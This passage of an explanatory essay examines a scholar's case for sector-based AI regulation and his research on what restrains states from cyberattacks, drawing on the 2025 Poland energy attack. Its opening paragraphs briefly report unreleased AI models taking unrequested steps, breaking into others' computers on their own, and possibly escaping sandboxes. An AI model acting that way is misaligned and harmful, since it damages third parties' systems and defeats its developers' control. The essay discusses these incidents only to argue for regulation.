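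In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue that such incidents are a reason to regulate development itself. No customer had access to the models, so safeguards on released products would have come too late. Better sandboxes would help, but a capable enough model might escape even the best one available. Companies could slow down until their controls improve, but each fears that a rival would then pull ahead for good. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee the creation of science-based protocols for AI research.

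Their argument exposes a gap in regulation by sector, because a sector regulator gets its authority from a use, such as treating a patient or driving on a road, and an unreleased model has no use yet. Edelman's comparison with C++ also fails here, because these models took steps that nobody had asked them to take, whereas a programming language does nothing until someone writes a program in it.

Some states already regulate developers directly. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Both require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, regardless of their use. It also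 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, so it covers some activity before release.

One reply in defense of existing law comes from Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration. In Farrar (2026), in *Harvard Expert*, he asked why people should treat AI differently from other products. He thought catastrophic risk deserved serious attention but got a disproportionate share of it, since most people will encounter AI in areas like health care, finance and employment. Existing law could also apply in the Hugging Face case, because a company can be sued for negligence if its experiment damages someone else's computers.

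But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and laws against hacking generally require intent, which may be impossible to show when a model breaks in on its own. Pascal himself made an exception for autonomous agents, which worried him, and he hoped the Hugging Face episode had alerted people to the danger.

A better version of the reply is that sector law has long covered development. A drug company needs permission to test an experimental drug on people, and California requires a permit to test driverless cars on public roads. Governments could treat the training and testing of the most capable models as one more hazardous activity, with its own regulator. That would keep Edelman's principle that governments should regulate what people do with AI, but drop his suggestion that AI may need no governance of its own. Hospitals, police departments and carmakers would still need separate rules.

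### Edelman's later work on AI

It is unclear whether Edelman would still make his 2020 argument. Much of his public work on AI since then has been hosting discussions. He is president of the Institute for Education and founded its Future of AI Roundtable, a series of dinners in Washington, many at the EU ambassador's home. The June 2021 dinner was off the record, according to the institute, and its guests included the Transportation Department's under secretary for policy. They discussed how "well-targeted regulation" could speed up innovation.

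The institute's summaries report what the guests discussed but seldom who said what. In May 2023 the guests generally agreed that government should adapt existing consumer and safety protections to specific uses of AI, according to the Institute for Education's *IFE's Future of AI Roundtable Explores Recent AI Breakthroughs*. That is very close to Edelman's view. They also called for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and this examines the model itself as well as its uses. (The institute's staff admitted that generative AI wrote the first draft of this summary, which they called "mediocre" and heavily edited.)

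By September 2023 the guests wanted to identify what makes AI's risks different from others, according to the Institute for Education's *EU-IFE Roundtable* (2023). In May 2024 some worried that regulating too early would make a country less competitive, especially if it did nothing to train workers, according to the Institute for Education's *Multipolar AI?* (2024). The director of the US government's AI Safety Institute attended that dinner. Edelman presumably helped choose the topics and guests, so the dinners show what interested him, but they are weak evidence of what he believed. He was still involved in February 2025, when he hosted an AI dinner with Belgium's ambassador, according to the Institute for Education's *IFE hosts "The AI Edge"* (2025).

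The 2024 dinner was about China, which has become a large part of Edelman's work. He is a nonresident senior fellow at the China center of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The dinner guests thought the United States and China each risked overestimating the other's AI, which could make both less secure. Edelman made a related point in his own undated essay in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*. He warned that people's hallucinations about AI may prove more dangerous than those of AI systems, and he presented AI as an unexpected way to reduce risk.

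In June 2026 he and two Brookings colleagues discussed the different AI strategies of the US and China on a podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). A week later he recorded another episode, Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), on the sidelines of a United Nations conference on AI. Brookings listed him both times as director of the MIT project. These listings are better evidence than the old conference biographies that he still uses the title, but they don't show that the project is active.

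Sector rules offer little help with the problem Edelman now discusses, because a government that fears a rival's AI is unlikely to assess it one industry at a time.

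## Research on what restrains states from cyberattacks

In 2008 Edelman sat in a secure room where US officials were debating whether to go after a particular target by cyber means. Just under ten years later he was in the same room, debating the same question. He told the MIT Center for International Studies in 2019 that 29 of the 30 people at the later meeting were new and that they had learned little from the earlier decision. He called it "groundhog day for public policy." He didn't name the target or say what either group decided, so his account doesn't show that either group chose badly.

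Edelman concluded that officials still didn't understand how cybersecurity fits into international security. Governments were starting to agree on which rules apply online but knew little about whether those rules would change behavior. He wanted to know what would restrain "the otherwise rational desire for states to use offensive cyber tools," especially in large attacks on each other. A state that drops an attack because it expects the code to fail isn't restrained in this sense.

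In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Cyberattacks in international relations* (2013), Edelman asked which forces might keep states from using cyberattacks that would help them militarily. He returned to the question in his book *Rethinking Cyber Warfare* (2024), published by Oxford University Press. The thesis is four years older than the MIT project, so the research is mostly Edelman's own, though he was finishing the book while he directed the project.

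Glenn Gerstell, the general counsel of the National Security Agency from 2015 to 2020, reviewed the book in *What Drives — and Deters — Cyber Warfare?* and quoted its definition of a cyberattack. The definition covers acts of coercion or sabotage that exploit security flaws in networks and disrupt or destroy infrastructure "to significant national security effect." It excludes spying, theft and disinformation, which make up most of what governments do to each other online. Edelman's first example is from April 2007, when floods of junk traffic knocked Estonian websites offline. He blames Russia, which never accepted responsibility.

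Few attacks meet this definition, so Edelman argues by analogy. He identifies the important features of cyberattacks and looks at how states treated earlier weapons and tactics that shared them. This gives him a century of precedents instead of 17 years of incidents, but his conclusions depend on which features he chooses.

### Do cyberattacks work well enough to need restraining?

Many scholars doubt that cyberattacks give the attacker a strategic advantage, which is a premise of Edelman's question. A New York Times article on cyberwar and Ukraine cited two of the main skeptical works. Thomas Rid argued in a 2013 book that cyberattacks are rarely violent and aren't inherently acts of war. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied the fighting in Ukraine and Syria and found in 2017 that cyber activity "failed to compel discernible changes in battlefield behavior."

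Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the doubters a larger example. Analysts had expected cyber operations to be critical to Russia's strategy, according to *Putin’s invasion of Ukraine didn’t rely on cyberwarfare. Here’s why* (Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues, 2022). Lonergan and colleagues' own research had found that such operations don't win wars. Russia did launch cyberattacks on government websites, energy and telecom companies, banks and the media. Its greatest success was disrupting a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat, but the Washington think tank CSIS judged in *Cyber War and Ukraine* that even this brought no military advantage.

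Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, directly tested whether restraint explained why Russia did not do more, and found other explanations more convincing. On Bateman's account, Russia mostly lacked the capacity. It could apparently keep up the necessary pace of attacks for only a few weeks, and it made the shortage worse by continuing to hack targets elsewhere and making little use of cybercriminals. Ukraine had also invested in its defenses for years and had help from powerful companies and governments.

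If this is true of states in general, they hold back because cyberattacks achieve less than they hoped, and law and deterrence explain little of their restraint. Edelman's question partly avoids this objection because it covers only attacks that would be advantageous, whether or not most are. The evidence from Ukraine also comes from an army that was already firing missiles and could destroy a power station without any code. In peacetime, a missile strike would start a war, so a cyberattack that cuts power has fewer substitutes and may be more useful. The objection is therefore strong for wartime attacks but weaker for the peacetime attacks that restraint would have to prevent.

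Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness had proposed a different theory of cyber restraint in a 2015 book. They counted known incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs. They thought states held back partly for fear of retaliation and harm to civilians. In a scholars' roundtable on the book at H-Diplo/ISSF, Paul Diehl called it "path-breaking even though far from definitive." The count is useful for showing how often rivals don't attack, but it can't show why, because the data don't distinguish states that couldn't attack from those that chose not to.

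### Deterrence when nobody can do the sums

Deterrence works when an attacker expects to lose more from the victim's response than it gains from the attack. Suppose an attack is worth $100 million to a government, and the sanctions that might follow would cost it $500 million. The government should hold back if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 20%. It needs rough estimates of all three numbers to make this calculation. Governments have such estimates for nuclear weapons because they know roughly what a warhead does and how the victim would retaliate.

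Edelman thinks cyberattacks ruin this calculation. The attacker doesn't know whether the victim will identify it with enough confidence to act, and the response could be anything from a public scolding to economic sanctions. As Gerstell explains, governments can accept those risks and still expect to come out ahead. Edelman concludes that cyber capabilities are "both poor deterrence and difficult to deter," so a state can't protect itself just by building a larger arsenal of them. (A state that shows off a cyberweapon also risks telling its rival which flaw to fix.)

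Gerstell has more hope for what the thesis named "structural deterrence," which states practice by "shaping the international environment through alliances and law to favor their strengths." His example is China, which might limit its attacks if it expected them to damage its trade and political relations with a wide group of democracies as well as the victim. For this to work, the attacker must have valuable relationships to lose, and the victim's allies must believe the accusation and act on it together.

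North Korea has few such relationships, and Russia has lost many since 2022. In the 2019 interview, Edelman called Russia the biggest troublemaker and said its foreign policy aimed to discredit Western democratic government, so it may not mind Western outrage much. Structural deterrence is probably most useful against China. Each sanction Western governments impose for other reasons leaves them with less to threaten.

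Other scholars think deterrence is the wrong model. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argued in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states are in constant contact through shared networks and gain by continually exploiting each other's weaknesses without starting a war. In their view, a government that waits to punish attacks will keep losing ground, so it should look for openings and close them every day. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) draws on this work, treats most cyber activity as ordinary statecraft, and warns that leaders who call cyberattacks warfare may respond too violently. Soesanto, in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, wrote of the "rise and death" of cyber deterrence.

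Edelman's definition excludes most of what persistence theory explains. The theory covers constant contest, such as years of stealing a rival's industrial designs, but it is less help in explaining why states so rarely black out a city. But many small thefts may together do as much harm as one large attack. If they do, Edelman's threshold leaves out a big part of the problem.

Edelman's verdict on deterrence is firmer in the book than in the 2019 interview, where he said only that rumors of its success "might be somewhat exaggerated and based on a limited number of data points." There may never be many data points, because the only sign of successful deterrence is an absence of attacks, which makes it hard to prove that deterrence has worked and nearly as hard to prove that it hasn't.

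### Sudden effects and planted access

In the interview, Edelman gave two reasons why cyberattacks partly destabilize deterrence. One is their speed. Before an invasion, tanks gather at the border for weeks, giving the defender time to issue threats, call its allies or offer a deal. An attacker that already has access to a power company's controls may need only seconds to use it, so the defender has to make its threats before it knows of any danger.

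The other is what the military calls "operational preparation of the environment," in which hackers enter a network long before they intend to do any damage. Edelman said this raised questions about "state intentions and culpability." Hackers can use much the same access to read documents or to shut down a plant, and they may not have decided which to do. If the victim retaliates as soon as it finds them, it may be punishing espionage, which states generally tolerate, but if it waits for proof of something worse, the proof may be the shutdown itself.

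In February 2024, American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transportation and water organizations in the United States. The hackers had stayed in some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies thought the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis, since some of the targets had little value for spying. China denied the accusation.

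Hurel and Mott address this kind of access in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*. They advise governments to signal their red lines credibly, including when an operation might count as a threat or use of force, while keeping some strategic ambiguity. These aims conflict because a precise red line encourages hackers to do everything just short of it, while a vague one may not deter them. Governments probably need a fairly precise line for planted access, because the victim can still remove the hackers before they do any damage.

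### What the Sony case proves

In November 2014, hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its internal emails. They later demanded that the company withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea on December 19, less than four weeks after the attack came to light. In 2019, Edelman used the case to answer people who still believed that attributing cyberattacks was impossible, saying that attribution can be "swift and surprising."

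The Sony case shows that attribution is possible, but it is only one case and an unusually easy one. The demand pointed to North Korea, and American intelligence had reportedly been inside North Korean networks for years. A country without such access might have taken much longer to identify the attacker, or never identified it at all.

The demand also illustrates Blagden's (2020) broader argument in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that attribution is an "exaggerated problem." To coerce someone, an attacker has to make clear what it wants, which narrows the list of suspects. This doesn't help with quiet sabotage, and a third country could fake a demand to frame someone else.

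Even when a government knows who carried out an attack, it may struggle to convince others. The FBI kept some of its evidence secret, and several private security researchers doubted its conclusion at the time. Carr (2017) explains in *Attribution in International Order* that diplomacy and international law developed on the assumption that everyone can tell which state did what. When they can't, an accused state can deny everything, and other governments have an excuse not to get involved. This weakens structural deterrence most, because it needs allies to act on an accusation they may be unable to check.

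Attribution did not stop North Korea either. The United States imposed more sanctions in January 2015. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, and the United States blamed North Korea for that too. The Sony attack may not count as a cyberattack by Edelman's definition, since it targeted a film studio and President Obama called it "cyber vandalism."

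### Law without a clear threshold

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states and lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack." The law can restrain an attacker because most governments, even authoritarian ones, want others to see them as law-abiding, and because a clear violation gives the victim a right to respond.

Both depend on agreement about what counts as a violation. Edelman examines whether a cyberattack is a use of force, whether it otherwise violates a state's integrity or independence, and when it justifies self-defense. Bombing a bank is plainly a use of force, but it is much less clear whether deleting the bank's records is, if nobody gets hurt. Even when an attack kills people, governments may disagree about how the attacked state can respond. Gerstell reports that Edelman thinks these "practical ambiguities" limit what the law can do now, but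 expects it to do more if states develop it further.

Kello (2021) is much more pessimistic in *Cyber legalism*. Western leaders repeatedly warn that attacks on their countries are serious but fail to punish the attackers. He thinks this is partly because the West relies on existing law and norms. If so, clearer rules won't help much, because the victims already know who wronged them and still do little about it.

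Kello's argument is stronger in the short run. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Russians agreed that states shouldn't damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military officers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. But law may still make structural deterrence easier, because allies who have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation have less to argue about afterward.

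The law's vagueness can also hide how dangerous the situation is. According to McKenna's *Will cyber war happen?* (2022), no attack by cyber means alone has ever led to a conventional military response. McKenna doubts that any tacit agreement behind this restraint is robust, since states can interpret the same act differently. An attacker that relies on such an agreement could start a war by mistake.

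### The analogy with mustard gas

Edelman puts the most hope in what he calls "shared notions of humanity." Gerstell considers this the most original and potentially most powerful idea in the book. States have mostly stopped using chemical weapons, biological weapons and land mines, partly because people find them abhorrent, and Edelman thinks a similar taboo could develop against cyberattacks. In 2019 he had said only that people who completely dismiss norms and formal controls "probably do so at their own peril."

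The book examines whether cyberattacks, like those older weapons, are open to the objections that they strike indiscriminately, injure people whom the laws of war protect, and cause disproportionate harm. Edelman finds some informal agreement already that attacks shouldn't hurt medical staff or rescue workers, or cut off civilians' food, water and other essential supplies. He proposes developing this into a concrete norm over many years. Like the ban on attacking dams that he discussed in 2017, such a norm would protect certain targets whatever the weapon, so it would avoid the trouble with banning code.

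A review in *Choice*, a magazine for academic librarians, recommended the book and compared the people now devising cyber norms with early 20th-century scholars horrified by mustard gas. The comparison suggests that cyber norms may take hold slowly. Germany first used mustard gas in 1917, and a 1925 treaty banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but Italy used them in Ethiopia a decade later, Iraq in the 1980s, and Syria in the 2010s. The United States, Russia and China never joined the land mine treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia, including Estonia, gave notice that they were leaving it.

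Gas was also a better subject for a taboo because its victims were easy to photograph. When hackers shut down a hospital's computers, patients may die because an ambulance had to drive farther, but nobody can be sure which ones. The deaths can only be estimated statistically, which makes it harder to build revulsion against the attack.

A general treaty is unlikely to come first. Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues, in *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace*, thought the prospects for a comprehensive agreement "appear dim" after almost a decade of talks, though they still saw a use for norms. *Cyberwarfare norms and the attribution imperative* suggests that governments could get around the stalled negotiations by publicly naming attackers repeatedly until practical norms take hold. That fits Edelman's idea that norms grow slowly, but it could also backfire if attackers face many accusations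 without consequences and learn that they can ignore the norm.

### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, about a year and a half after the book came out, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The weather was freezing. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported a month later that the hackers had aimed only to destroy. They had been in the heating plant's network long before they tried to wipe its computers, so the attack combined planted access with a sudden strike, as Edelman had described in 2019. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity, and the plant kept supplying heat.

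Poland's membership in NATO and the European Union did not deter the hackers. If Russia was behind them, as the investigators believed, this fits Edelman's low opinion of ordinary deterrence and suggests that structural deterrence is weak against a country already under heavy sanctions.

Attribution was disputed, as it had been with Sony. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group that American officials connect with Russia's domestic security service, while the security company ESET blamed a group from Russian military intelligence. This disagreement would be serious in a criminal trial but matters less for diplomacy, since both services answer to the same government.

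The case counts more against Edelman's hopes for humanitarian norms. Heating in midwinter is surely among the supplies civilians can't do without, and the hackers attacked it anyway. He never claimed such a norm was strong yet, so one attack doesn't refute him, but the informal agreement he found did not protect this target. Bateman's explanation fits the attack better, because the hackers seem to have been willing to cause far more damage than they did. Half a million customers kept their heat because security software at the plant blocked the wiping program.
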